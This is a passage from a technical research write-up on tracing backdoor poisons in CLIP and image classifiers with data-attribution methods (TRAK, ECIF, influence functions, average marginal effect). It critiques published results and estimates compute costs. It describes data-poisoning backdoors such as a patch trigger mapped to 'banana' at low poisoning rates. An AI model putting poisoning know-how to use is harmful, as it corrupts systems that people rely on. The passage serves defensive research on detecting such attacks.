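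*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error that each of TRAK's approximations adds. The Newton step does little harm, but the linear approximation and the projection can both distort the scores badly, and the exact order of the training examples can differ a lot from the true one. Even so, examples with a very large influence stay separate from those with a small one. This is encouraging, because an investigator cares more about getting the poisons into the top few hundred than about their order there. By their estimates, the separation shrinks with the square root of the number of projected dimensions, $k$, so using a quarter of the dimensions would halve it.

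I would not lean too heavily on this result for CLIP, though.

Tong and colleagues' main theorems assume that a model has fewer parameters than training examples. CC3M has about three million pairs, but the smallest model that reliably learned Carlini and Terzis's backdoor had 30 million parameters. Tong and colleagues also compare two extremes, a query identical to a training example and a query independent of it. A triggered test image falls between the two because it shares little with the poisoned pairs except a patch and a subject.

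### The output function for CLIP

CLIP has no fixed classes, but its loss sets two classification problems for each pair in a batch, image to caption and caption to image. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities of the right answers. With $s_{ij}$ and $\tau$ as in the loss, the first probability and its log-odds are

$$p_1=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}$$

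The right caption drops out of the sum because $1-p_1$ is the total probability of the wrong ones. The second problem works the same way with $s_{ji}$ in place of $s_{ij}$. Park and colleagues add the two log-odds to get CLIP's output function:

$$f(z_i;\theta)=-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(s_{ji}-s_{ii})/\tau}$$

The TRAK paper omits the temperature $\tau$ and writes the sums over all $j$, including $j=i$. Including $j=i$ matters because the expression then equals $\log p_1+\log p_2$, which is the pair's loss with the sign reversed. Elsewhere, the paper describes the loss as a poor output function because it is so far from linear.

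For example, in the batch of three from the first section, the patched street scene has similarities of 0.10 with the dog caption, 0.20 with the church caption and 0.05 with its own banana caption. The banana caption has a similarity of 0.05 with each of the other two images, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

- Image to caption: $-\log(e^{0.5}+e^{1.5})\approx-1.81$
- Caption to image: $-\log(e^{0}+e^{0})\approx-0.69$
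- Sum: $f\approx-2.51$

If training raises the pair's own similarity to 0.30 and nothing else changes, $f$ rises by 5, to 2.49. Raising the similarity by another 0.25 would add 5 again. The pair's loss (the sum of its two negative logarithms) falls by 2.50 the first time and by 0.51 the second. A linear approximation is therefore exact for the log-odds here but poor for the loss.

The reduction to logistic regression is less exact for CLIP than for a classifier, because CLIP's loss is the sum of two logistic losses, one for each matching direction, not a single logistic loss of the summed log-odds. Strictly, each half of the gradient should have its own weight, $1-p_1$ or $1-p_2$. The TRAK library's published code weights both halves by one minus the average of the two probabilities. For the poisoned pair above, the exact weights are 0.86 and 0.67 and the shared weight is 0.76, which is close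 enough. The gap would be larger for a pair whose caption is easy to identify from the image but also fits many other images.

### Writing the query for a backdoor

For a backdoor, the query is a triggered image $x'$ with the attacker's target caption $t$, such as "a photo of a banana". The investigator also has to decide which captions $C$ the target competes against:

$$f(q;\theta)=\frac{s(x',t)}{\tau}-\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{s(x',c)/\tau}$$

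This is only the image-to-caption half of the output function. Park and colleagues use both halves for queries as well as for training pairs, but the formula doesn't require it, because the Newton step estimates how the parameters would change, and one can multiply that change by the gradient of any output. The first half is enough here because a misclassified image is a failure to pick the right caption. If $C$ holds the captions of the other classes, the query is exactly the log-odds of "banana" in the zero-shot classifier where the fault appeared. For a search engine that returns the wrong picture for a phrase, the caption-to-image half would be the natural choice.

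The choice of $C$ can change the answer considerably. Suppose that $\tau$ is again 0.1 and the triggered image has similarities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 with the captions for dog, church and banana, and 0.28 with "ripe yellow fruit". Suppose also that without the poisons, its similarities with the banana and fruit captions would be 0.05 and 0.06.

| Captions in $C$ | Log-odds of "banana" with the poisons | Without them | Drop |
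|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, church | 0.69 | −1.81 | 2.50 |
| Dog, church, yellow fruit | −0.28 | −1.98 | 1.70 |
| Yellow fruit | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The same poisons have a large effect in the first row and almost none in the last, because they pulled the triggered image towards both bananas and yellow fruit. A comparison caption that nearly repeats the target therefore hides the attack. Captions drawn at random from the training data could easily include some about bananas, so it would be sensible to remove those from $C$.

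The temperature determines how much weight one close competitor gets. For the street scene in the batch of three, the church caption carries 73% of the weight in the gradient of the comparison term when $\tau$ is 0.1. It would carry nearly all of the weight at 0.01, the lowest value that OpenAI's CLIP allowed, and 52% with no temperature. Without a temperature, the output would be close to the image's similarity with its own caption minus its average similarity with the others.

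The TRAK library uses the temperature in the weights but not in the output function. For the comparisons, it draws 300 captions and 300 images by default from a stored set of embeddings. An embedding's chance of being drawn rises with its position in the set, so the first is never drawn and the last ones are drawn about twice as often as the average. The code also treats the stored embeddings as constants, so the gradient ignores how a change in the parameters would change these embeddings too.

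Anyone using the library on CLIP should also check the weights $1-p_i$, which the code computes from whatever batch the user passes in. If each batch contains only one pair, the correct caption is the only option, so its probability is 1, its weight is 0, and every score would be zero. The library's TRAK tutorial for CLIP loads its images one at a time, so code copied from it could have this problem.

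Scores are linear in the query's gradient, so combining queries takes little compute. Averaging the gradients of fifty triggered images gives each training pair the average of its fifty scores, and effects specific to one street scene should largely average out. Subtracting the average gradient of the same images without the patch would leave mainly the trigger's contribution. Park and colleagues did not try either method on a backdoor.

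### Removing the top-scoring pairs from MS COCO

For the removal test described in the first section, Park and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder for 100 epochs with batches of 600 pairs. They computed the scores from 100 models and retrained ten times for each of the 100 target pairs.

Besides the nearest neighbours, they compared TRAK with TracIn, an older method that multiplies the gradients of the query and the training example at several points during training and adds up the results. Park and colleagues report these average drops in the similarity between the target image and its caption:

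| Pairs removed | TRAK | Nearest neighbours | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

They divided each cosine similarity by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all image-caption similarities in the dataset, so 0.36 means a little over a third of that range. They describe TracIn's effect as not significant. TracIn lacks TRAK's inverse matrix, so this agrees with the collapse they saw on the cats and dogs when they removed the matrix.

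The 400 pairs were less than 0.5% of the training set, so TRAK clearly found pairs that mattered. But nobody had planted these associations, so there was no list of responsible pairs to compare the ranking with, and the test couldn't measure recall or precision. A drop in similarity also doesn't mean that the model has lost the association. A triggered image's similarity to "banana" could fall by a third of the range and still be higher than its similarity to any other class.

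In one of the examples, the target image showed giraffes and its caption was "a couple of animals that are walking around the grass". The nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, but the pairs with the highest TRAK scores had captions containing "a couple of animals", and their images did not always include a giraffe. A query that uses "a photo of a banana" might likewise bring up clean pairs whose captions begin with "a photo of", so it seems wise to average the scores over several wordings of the caption.

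### Causing a fact and stating it

In the language-model experiment from the first section, Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million short encyclopedia texts. An existing benchmark lists which facts each text states. They ranked the texts for each fact that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

TRAK did poorly at finding texts that state a given fact. The benchmark scores each fact by the rank of the first correct text (1 for first place, 1/2 for second) and averages the scores. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09, while BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 0.77.

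Removing texts and retraining the model reversed the order. For 50 facts that the model had learned, deleting TRAK's top 500 texts per fact produced the 34% fall in accuracy mentioned earlier. Deleting BM25's top 500 lowered accuracy by only 10%, and deleting the texts that state the facts lowered it by 12%. The chart in the conference version by Park and colleagues gives 12% and 16.5% for these two, which leaves the order unchanged. Part of the gap between TRAK and the texts that state the facts may come from deleting more texts for TRAK (17,914 compared with 10,780), but this can't explain the gap between TRAK and BM25, for which 18,146 texts were deleted.

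Park and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The benchmark may miss some texts that state a fact. The model may also combine facts, such as where the largest pyramid is and which country Giza is in. Or it may learn from the form of a sentence, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it call someone from Korea Korean.

A model can learn a fact from clean text even if no single text states it, but it can hardly learn from clean pairs that a particular checkerboard means "banana", so deleting all the poisons should end the attack. The backdoor also relies on clean pictures of bananas, though, and deleting enough of those could weaken it too. If an investigator removes the top-scoring pairs, retrains the model and finds that triggered images no longer match "banana", that doesn't prove the removed pairs were poisoned. It helps to check whether the retrained model still recognises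 real bananas.

### Storage and computing time

A projected gradient with 4,000 entries in 32-bit numbers takes up 16 kilobytes. The total grows in proportion to the number of pairs, dimensions and models:

| Dimensions | Models | 3 million pairs | 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 48 GB | 6.4 TB |
| 4,000 | 100 | 4.8 TB | 640 TB |
| 20,000 | 1 | 240 GB | 32 TB |
| 20,000 | 100 | 24 TB | 3,200 TB |

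The last two rows use the number of dimensions from the MS COCO experiment. An investigator who already has the query can avoid most of this storage. A first pass over the data adds up $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which takes only 64 MB at 4,000 dimensions. A second pass recomputes each gradient, multiplies it by $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(q)$, and keeps one number per pair. This doubles the time spent on gradients, and each later query needs another pass.

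Training the models takes more resources than storing the gradients. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 100 GPU-hours to train one model on CC3M, so a hundred models would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, or about half that with half-size subsets. Using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, reduces the number of training runs needed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.355 from 100 separate models and 0.329 from 100 checkpoints of five models. Five runs on CC3M would take about 500 GPU-hours. An investigator may also have saved checkpoints from the suspect run, which need no new training and are certain to come from the model with the fault.

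The next step is to compute the gradients. Carlini and Terzis trained each model for 30 passes over the data in 100 GPU-hours, so one pass took a little over three GPU-hours. If a pass to compute gradients takes about as long, a hundred checkpoints need about 330 GPU-hours for three million pairs and 44,000 for 400 million. The real figures would probably be higher, since TRAK needs a separate gradient for every pair and training needs only one per batch.

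Projecting the gradient of a model with 100 million parameters down to 4,000 dimensions adds 400 billion multiplications per pair. Storing the random matrix is also a problem, because it would take more than a terabyte for a model with 300 million parameters, even with only 1,024 dimensions. Park and colleagues wrote GPU code that generates the matrix entries as needed instead of storing them, which made the projection over 200 times faster than building the matrix in blocks.

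Later methods need even less computation and storage. Many entries in a single example's gradient are zero or close to it, so *GraSS* (2025) discards most of the entries and then applies a sparse projection. Its time and memory use therefore grow more slowly than the number of parameters. *LoRIF* (2026) saves disk space by arranging each layer's projected gradient as a small matrix and storing an approximation of it as a product of thinner matrices. A 64 by 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, but its simplest approximation needs only two lists of 64 numbers, which is 32 times fewer. Scores from this simplest version were still useful, and using extra disk space for a larger projection improved them more than using it for a closer approximation. LoRIF works on linear layers, so it suits CLIP models built from transformers better than those that use the convolutional ResNet-50.

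Using a smaller model would reduce the compute needed for every step. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) claims that training data influences models consistently across scale, which would allow an investigator to compute scores on a small CLIP model and apply them to a large one. However, the small model must be large enough to learn the backdoor, or it can't help trace it. Carlini and Terzis's model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor.

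## Influence functions for a loss in which every pair is compared with others

TRAK treats each training pair as a separate prediction and estimates the effect of removing it. In CLIP, removing a pair also removes a wrong answer that the other pairs in its batch are compared with. In *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) try to capture both effects with a method called ECIF (Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss). It builds on the classical influence function, which Koh and Liang took from robust statistics and applied to neural networks.

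### The classical formula

Suppose that the training loss has one term per example, $L(\theta)=\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$, and that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the loss becomes $L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$. The gradient has to be zero at the new minimum as well, and this condition determines how fast the parameters move:

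$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon=-1$, which gives the estimated change in the parameters and, from that, the attribution of $z$ for a query $q$ with output $f$:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\hat\theta),\qquad a(z)\approx-\nabla_\theta f(q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

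The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a simple test of the formula, because an average minimises half the sum of squared distances to the numbers. The average is 4, the Hessian is also 4 (one for each number), and the gradient of the last number's term is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 lowers the average by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5, but the true average is 2. The formula is wrong here because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a complete removal, and removing one of four numbers reduces the curvature by a quarter. Removing one pair among three million has much less effect on the curvature, so this error should usually be small for a single pair.

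Neural networks pose a more serious problem, because the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum that training has reached. A deep network's loss usually has flat directions, so its Hessian has no inverse. Hu and colleagues add a small constant $\delta$ to the Hessian's diagonal, which corresponds to a penalty on large parameters. The Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters also has $10^{16}$ entries, so every practical method approximates it. TRAK replaces it with $\Phi^\top\Phi$, the matrix of products of projected gradients.

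### Two roles for every pair

The classical derivation also needs a term $\ell(z;\theta)$ that contains all of the loss's dependence on $z$. CLIP's loss has no such term. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, each pair has two matching problems, one for its image and one for its caption, and it also appears as a wrong answer in the other 2,046. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2025) describes the same obstacle more generally, for losses that don't split into a sum over single data points, including contrastive and ranking losses.

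Hu and colleagues handle the two roles separately. A pair's positive role consists of its own two matching problems, which are separate terms in the loss, so the classical method works on them unchanged. For pair $n$, these terms add up to the pair's own loss, $\mathrm{Pos}_n=-\log p_1-\log p_2$, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ as in the previous section.

The negative role is harder because the pair sits inside the denominators of the other pairs' losses. Hu and colleagues fade it out gradually. They multiply its contribution to each of those denominators by a number $\zeta$, which is the same as adding $\log\zeta$ to the scaled similarity. For the image of another pair $k$, with $s_{kj}$ again for its similarity to caption $j$, the loss becomes

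$$\ell_k(\zeta)=-\frac{s_{kk}}{\tau}+\log\Big(\sum_{j\neq n}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}+\zeta\,e^{s_{kn}/\tau}\Big)$$

At $\zeta=1$ this is the ordinary loss, and at $\zeta=0$ caption $n$ has gone. To separate the pair's contribution from the rest, they take the slope at $\zeta=1$ and extend it in a straight line to zero. The slope is

$$\frac{d\ell_k}{d\zeta}\bigg|_{\zeta=1}=\frac{e^{s_{kn}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}=p_{kn}$$

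This is the probability with which the model picks caption $n$ for image $k$. Write $p'_{kn}$ for the corresponding probability that it picks image $n$ for caption $k$. The negative part is then the sum of these probabilities over the rest of the batch, and removing the pair from both roles changes the parameters by about

$$\hat\theta_{-n}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\big(\mathrm{Pos}_n+\mathrm{Neg}_n\big),\qquad \mathrm{Neg}_n=\sum_{k\neq n}\big(p_{kn}+p'_{kn}\big)$$

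ECIF keeps the two parts separate and adds them only when it computes a score. For a group of pairs, the positive part is the sum of the pairs' positive parts, and the negative part covers only the matching problems of pairs outside the group. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, most poisoned pairs share their batch with no other poisoned pair, so the estimate for the whole poisoned set is close to the sum of the estimates for individual pairs. It therefore has the same weakness as any sum of scores when there are more poisons than the attack needs.

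Keeping the positive and negative parts separate could help find poisoned pairs. In the batch of three from the first section, the church caption is the strongest wrong answer for the patched street scene. Pushing the picture away from "church" helps move it towards "banana", so the clean church pair contributes to the backdoor through its negative role. A poisoned pair contributes mainly through its positive role, which ties the patch to the banana caption. Its negative role may even weaken the backdoor, because the loss pushes the patched image away from the captions of any clean banana pairs in the batch. Ranking by the positive part alone might therefore put fewer clean pairs at the top.

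### The negative term as printed

The formula for $\mathrm{Neg}_n$ above corrects an error in the January 2025 revision of the paper, where Hu and colleagues print the reciprocal of $p_{kn}$, with the sum in the numerator and the single exponential in the denominator. The same expression appears in the main derivation, the algorithm and the appendix, but differentiating their loss gives $p_{kn}$.

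The team presented the work at ICLR 2026 under the same title. The poster by Xie, Ren and colleagues mentions the negative term but doesn't show it in full. Papernotes' machine-written summary of the conference paper still shows the reciprocal.

The batch of three shows how much difference this makes. The poisoned pair is a wrong answer in four matching problems. For each, the table gives the probability that the model picks it, the exact drop in loss when it leaves, and the reciprocal:

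| Matching problem | Probability $p$ | Exact drop, $-\log(1-p)$ | Reciprocal, $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog image picks a caption | 0.07 | 0.07 | 14.2 |
| Church image picks a caption | 0.07 | 0.07 | 14.2 |
| Dog caption picks an image | 0.11 | 0.12 | 9.0 |
| Church caption picks an image | 0.25 | 0.29 | 3.9 |

The street scene competes most with the church picture, and the reciprocal gives that problem the lowest value. What enters the influence formula is the gradient, and there the error is worse:

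$$\nabla p_{kn}=p_{kn}\,v,\qquad \nabla\frac{1}{p_{kn}}=-\frac{1}{p_{kn}}\,v,\qquad v=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\nabla s_{kn}-\sum_j p_{kj}\nabla s_{kj}\Big)$$

The reciprocal reverses the weighting, so the pairs that compete least get the most weight. At the lowest temperature OpenAI's CLIP allowed, 0.01, a wrong caption whose similarity is 0.2 below the right one has a probability of at most about two in a billion. Its reciprocal is close to 500 million. In code that used the printed formula, such irrelevant pairs would outweigh all the others. But the models updated with ECIF kept their accuracy, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is only in the paper's text. Anyone who implements ECIF from the paper should use the probability, not its reciprocal.

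The straight-line approximation replaces $-\log(1-p)$ with $p$, which is accurate only when $p$ is small. For a wrong answer that the model picks with a probability of 0.9, the exact drop is 2.3 but the approximation gives 0.9, and the exact gradient is ten times the approximate one. Hu and colleagues stress that older influence functions underestimate these "hard negatives", but their own first-order term also underestimates them.

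No approximation is needed, because replacing $p$ with $-\log(1-p)$ makes $\mathrm{Pos}_n+\mathrm{Neg}_n$ exactly equal to the batch's loss with the pair minus its loss without it, and one can take the gradient of this difference directly.

Scoring training pairs for a single known query need not take much computation. The vector $w=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(q;\hat\theta)$ is the same for every training pair, and each score is the rate at which $\mathrm{Pos}_n+\mathrm{Neg}_n$ falls as the parameters move along $w$. An investigator could therefore embed the batch before and after moving the parameters a small step along $w$, then compare the two tables of similarities. These two forward passes would give a score for every pair in the batch without computing a separate gradient for each one. Computing $w$ is still difficult because it contains the inverse Hessian.

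### Turning a parameter change into a score

A large change in the parameters may have nothing to do with the behaviour under investigation. Hu and colleagues therefore define a task-related score, which estimates how removing a pair would change the loss on a chosen set of examples. With $g$ for the gradient of that loss, the change is

$$g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta(\mathrm{Pos}_n+\mathrm{Neg}_n)$$

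If this value is negative, removing the pair would lower the loss, so the pair harms the task. To find misaligned pairs, they compute the loss on a validation set of good image-text pairs and look for the training pairs that raise it most.

The January 2025 version of the paper gives the effect of removing an example as $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, which is actually the effect of adding weight to it. It also defines the task score with opposite signs in the text and the algorithm. Using the wrong sign would put the most useful pairs at the top of the list of suspects. A quick check is to score a training pair against its own classical loss term. Removing a pair should make the model fit it worse, so the estimated change in that loss has to be positive.

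The team found the task score unsatisfactory for tracing a wrong prediction, because some pairs move the parameters so far in all directions that they appear to influence every query. An unusual picture with a garbled caption could be one of these pairs, and a web scrape contains many pictures like that.

Their "relative" score limits how far the parameters may move. It asks which pair could change the loss on the misclassified example the most if every pair had the same small budget for changing the parameters. If a pair can move the parameters only along one direction $d$, the answer is proportional to

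$$\frac{|g^\top d|}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

If there are two directions, one for each role, and the weights can be chosen freely, the answer is the length of the projection of $g$ onto the plane spanned by the two directions.

Suppose that removing pair A would move the parameters by 10 units at an angle of 80° to $g$, and removing pair B would move them by 1 unit at an angle of 20°. The plain score ranks A first, at 1.74 times the length of $g$ against 0.94 times for B, while the relative score ranks B first, at 0.94 against 0.17 for A.

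The relative score could suit backdoors well, because memorised poisons have small gradients at the end of training and dividing by the length of the parameter change compensates for that. But the division can also rank a clean pair highly when its effect is tiny and happens to point in the right direction. The relative score also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a pair that caused the error from one that opposed it. The sign of the plain score can distinguish them.

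### Tests on fine-tuned models

The team started from a pretrained CLIP model whose image encoder, ViT-B/16, is a transformer that cuts each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This keeps the number of trainable parameters low, and so the Hessian small. They also used LOGRA, an existing method that projects the two factors of each layer's gradient before multiplying them, to avoid forming the full gradient. The data came from small classification datasets, such as collections of food, flower and aircraft photographs.

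In the first test, they removed part of the fine-tuning data and compared two models. One came from retraining without the removed data, and for the other they adjusted the existing parameters by ECIF's estimate. The next test removed the 10% of pairs that looked most harmful. Papernotes gives these accuracies in per cent, and the poster by Xie and colleagues confirms the random-removal figures for Food101 and CIFAR-100:

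| Dataset | Nothing removed | Random removal, retrained | Random removal, ECIF | Harmful 10% removed, retrained | Harmful 10% removed, ECIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 22.18 | 23.07 | 22.77 | 23.50 | 23.02 |
| Food101 | 83.85 | 84.93 | 84.87 | 84.83 | 84.90 |
| Flowers102 | 67.64 | 68.16 | 68.53 | 68.00 | 68.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.31 | 73.50 | 73.00 | 72.83 | 73.00 |

The accuracy of ECIF's model is within half a point of the retrained model's every time. This is encouraging, but overall accuracy is a coarse measure. Two models with the same accuracy can give different predictions for many individual images, and someone investigating a backdoor cares about one particular kind of image. The linear datamodeling score, which is measured on single outputs, would be more informative.

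The evidence that ECIF finds harmful pairs is weaker. If the columns share a set-up, retraining after removing random pairs did better than retraining after removing "harmful" ones on three of the four datasets. The differences are under a point, and the reported spread between runs is 0.17 to 0.35 for Food101 and CIFAR-100. In a chart for Food101, according to Papernotes, removing harmful pairs raised accuracy by about one point, while random removal lowered it. In another chart, randomly removing up to 30% of the data raised accuracy at first. A gain of one point on Food101 is therefore poor evidence that the removed pairs were harmful.

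Papernotes also reports a comparison with TRAK, TracIn and IF-EKFAC, a classical influence function with an approximate Hessian. After removal of the 10% of pairs that each method ranked most harmful, accuracy fell to 77–79% on Food101 and 58–62% on CIFAR-100. The summary concludes that these methods can't identify harmful pairs in contrastive training.

That conclusion seems too strong. When the team removed the pairs that ECIF rated most valuable on Food101, accuracy dropped only from 84.7% to 84.1%. A fall of more than five points from removing 10% is hard to explain by a bad choice of pairs alone. If the comparison used models adjusted by each method's estimate, as the ECIF column does, an adjustment of the wrong size could have caused the fall even if the method ranked the pairs sensibly.

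The reported running times changed between versions. The January 2025 version gave them in seconds in its table but in minutes in its text. The poster lists 875.4 seconds for retraining on Food101 and 436.8 seconds for ECIF, which are three and fifteen times the earlier figures, respectively. ECIF's advantage on this dataset therefore shrank from tenfold to twofold. Xie and colleagues claim time savings of 50–80%, but the figures on their poster give savings of 50% and 41% for its two datasets.

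In the test closest to a search for poisons, the team shuffled the labels of 10–30% of the training images, ranked the pairs by how much they harmed performance on the validation set, and inspected the top of the list. Eight of the top ten pairs had shuffled labels, compared with the one to three expected by chance. To trace wrong predictions, the team displayed the training images with the highest relative scores, which resembled the misclassified images in shape or texture. They didn't remove those images to see whether the errors went away, and in Park and colleagues' removal test, resemblance didn't reliably indicate cause.

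### From shuffled labels to a backdoor

Shuffled labels harm the model's performance on ordinary images, so a clean validation set can expose them. A backdoor leaves accuracy on such images intact, so removing the poisons would hardly change the validation loss, and the task score would be little help in finding them. The investigator would have to compute the score on triggered images paired with the attacker's caption. None of the ECIF experiments includes a trigger.

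The share of bad pairs was also at least a thousand times the 0.01% that can be enough to backdoor CLIP. Eight hits in ten with 10% of the labels wrong means the ranking raised the odds of a bad pair from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the same factor would give one poisoned pair in about 280 flagged pairs. Ten pairs are too few to measure the factor properly, and a triggered query might do much better than a general validation set, but this result alone doesn't show that the ranking would work at such a low rate.

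The team also did not train a model from scratch. Scores for the fine-tuning data give no information about poisons in CLIP's original training data, and applying ECIF to that data would mean working with all the model's parameters instead of LoRA's small matrices. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on ECIF's error, but only for convex losses, and CLIP's loss is not convex.

Training from scratch also complicates the negative role. ECIF's formula takes each pair's batch and position within that batch as given, but training normally reshuffles the batches on every pass through the data. In 30 passes with batches of 1,024, a pair in CC3M is compared with at most 30,690 others, about 1% of the dataset, and a second training run would compare it with different ones. An investigator without a record of the batches could average the negative part over several random batches to estimate the pair's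 typical effect as a wrong answer, but this may differ from its effect in the run that produced the faulty model.

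## Testing attribution on planted poisons: why plain scores often miss them

Researchers who plant a backdoor have a list of the poisoned examples, so they know what made the model misbehave. A good attribution method should rank those examples at the top for a triggered query. The removal test on MS COCO had no such list, and the ECIF test with shuffled labels had no trigger.

A short literature search found no published test of TRAK or ECIF on a backdoored CLIP model, though it could have missed one. Huang and colleagues compared detectors on poisoned CLIP models, but those detectors screen a whole dataset instead of tracing a particular query back to training examples. The evidence on tracing comes from image classifiers and language models.

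### Scores that change from run to run

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, proposed testing attribution scores on planted poisons because they found the usual test unreliable. Researchers had mostly compared the scores with leave-one-out retraining, which measures how a prediction changes when one example is removed from the training data. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard measured these changes in small image classifiers, then repeated the measurement with different initial weights. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.04 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for handwritten letters, so the measured effect of removing one example was almost entirely noise.

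Influence functions were just as unstable, with a correlation of 0.02 on the digits, even though these models were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.07 when only the order of the training data changed, and 0.01 when only the batch size changed. Averaging over 20 models made most of the other scores much more repeatable, but not influence functions.

The poisoning test used 1,000 training digits, including 100 zeros that carried a trigger and were relabelled as ones. A second version used the letters A and B from the CoMNIST dataset in the same way. Both versions compared the average scores of poisoned and clean training examples for triggered test images. On the digits, every score, averaged over 20 models, distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones. On the letters, only three did: two versions of TracIn, and the cosine similarity between the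 gradients of the query and the training example. Influence functions, the plain product of the two gradients, and representer points all failed.

Representer points had been among the more repeatable scores on the letters, with a correlation of 0.94 after averaging, so a repeatable score isn't necessarily correct. The successes are also weaker than they look, because a tenth of the digits were poisoned and a few poisons with very high scores could have raised the average while the rest ranked low.

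### Two of twenty poisons in the top 190

A second test on image classifiers used a much lower poisoning rate, 0.04%. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 20 triggered images among about 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They computed influence functions for the average loss on 20 triggered queries, and only two of the 20 poisons were among the 190 highest-scoring images.

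That is about 26 times as many as a random ranking would find on average, so the scores contained some information. But deleting those 190 images would have removed 188 clean ones and left 18 poisons in place.

A poor estimate of the removal effect could have caused this, so Lin and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They trained 39 models, each with one image left out. The omitted images were the ten with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, and all the remaining poisons. Many poisons had removal effects nearly as small as those of clean images, so even a perfect estimate would have missed them.

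### The redundancy problem

The poisons in a successful attack can all have removal effects near zero because they do the same job. Suppose that each poison raises the attack success rate by two percentage points until it reaches 100%, and that any further poisons add nothing (the numbers are invented):

| Poisons in the training data | Attack success rate | Drop if one more is removed |
|---|---|---|
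| 300 | 100% | 0 points |
| 299 | 100% | 0 points |
| 150 | 100% | 0 points |
| 50 | 100% | 2 points |
| 30 | 60% | 2 points |

When scoring starts from the full training set, every poison gets a score of zero. Redundancy leaves the poisons level with millions of clean pairs that also have almost no effect, rather than below them, so noise determines the order.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50 poisons. They could discard half of the training data at random without weakening the attack. The attack began to work somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data, or between about five and 25 poisons.

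Their solution was to measure each example's effect in random subsets of many sizes, including subsets with too few poisons for a reliable attack. They call this the average marginal effect:

$$\mathrm{AME}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset without $z$, and $U(S)$ is the probability that a model trained on $S$ gives the query the attacker's label. In the hypothetical example, a random tenth of the data contains about 30 poisons, and adding one more raises the attack's success rate by two percentage points.

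Measuring this separately for every example would require training too many models. Lin and colleagues instead trained one collection of models on random subsets and used a regression to find the examples whose presence best predicted the attacker's label. The regression assumes that only a few examples matter, which suits a poisoning attack. For the classifier with 20 poisons, 95% of the flagged images were poisons, and the method found 59% of the poisons. With 50 poisons, these figures were 97% and 54%.

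The method also distinguished between attacks. Lin and colleagues planted three triggers in one dataset, with 20 images for each trigger. When a query contained one of the triggers, the method selected that trigger's images with at least 96% precision. SCAn, an outlier detector, put nearly all the poisons in one group, along with many clean images.

The drawback is the number of models required. By their formula, the attack with 20 poisons needed about 2,500 models, and 300 poisons among three million pairs would need roughly 52,000. Training a single CLIP model on CC3M takes about 100 GPU-hours. In one of their tests, fine-tuning the suspect model on each subset was about 14 times faster than training from scratch. But with the 20 poisons, fine-tuning lowered recall to 0.8%, and raising recall to 65% took six times as many models.

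Grouping the data greatly reduces the number of models needed. Lin and colleagues divided 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 5,025 sources by URL and put 100 triggered images into five of them. Using 739 fine-tuned models, they found 78% of the poisoned sources, with no false positives. Grouping by domain could work the same way for a CLIP dataset poisoned through a few expired domains. It would help less against an attacker who spreads the poisons over hundreds of websites.

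### Near-perfect retrieval, but not with TRAK

Some methods find nearly every poison in an image classifier's training data without any retraining. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images from each of the ten classes. Each class had its own trigger, a 3-by-3 pattern of black and white pixels in the corner of the image, and the poisoned images carried the label of the next class. The attack worked almost every time and left accuracy on clean images unchanged.

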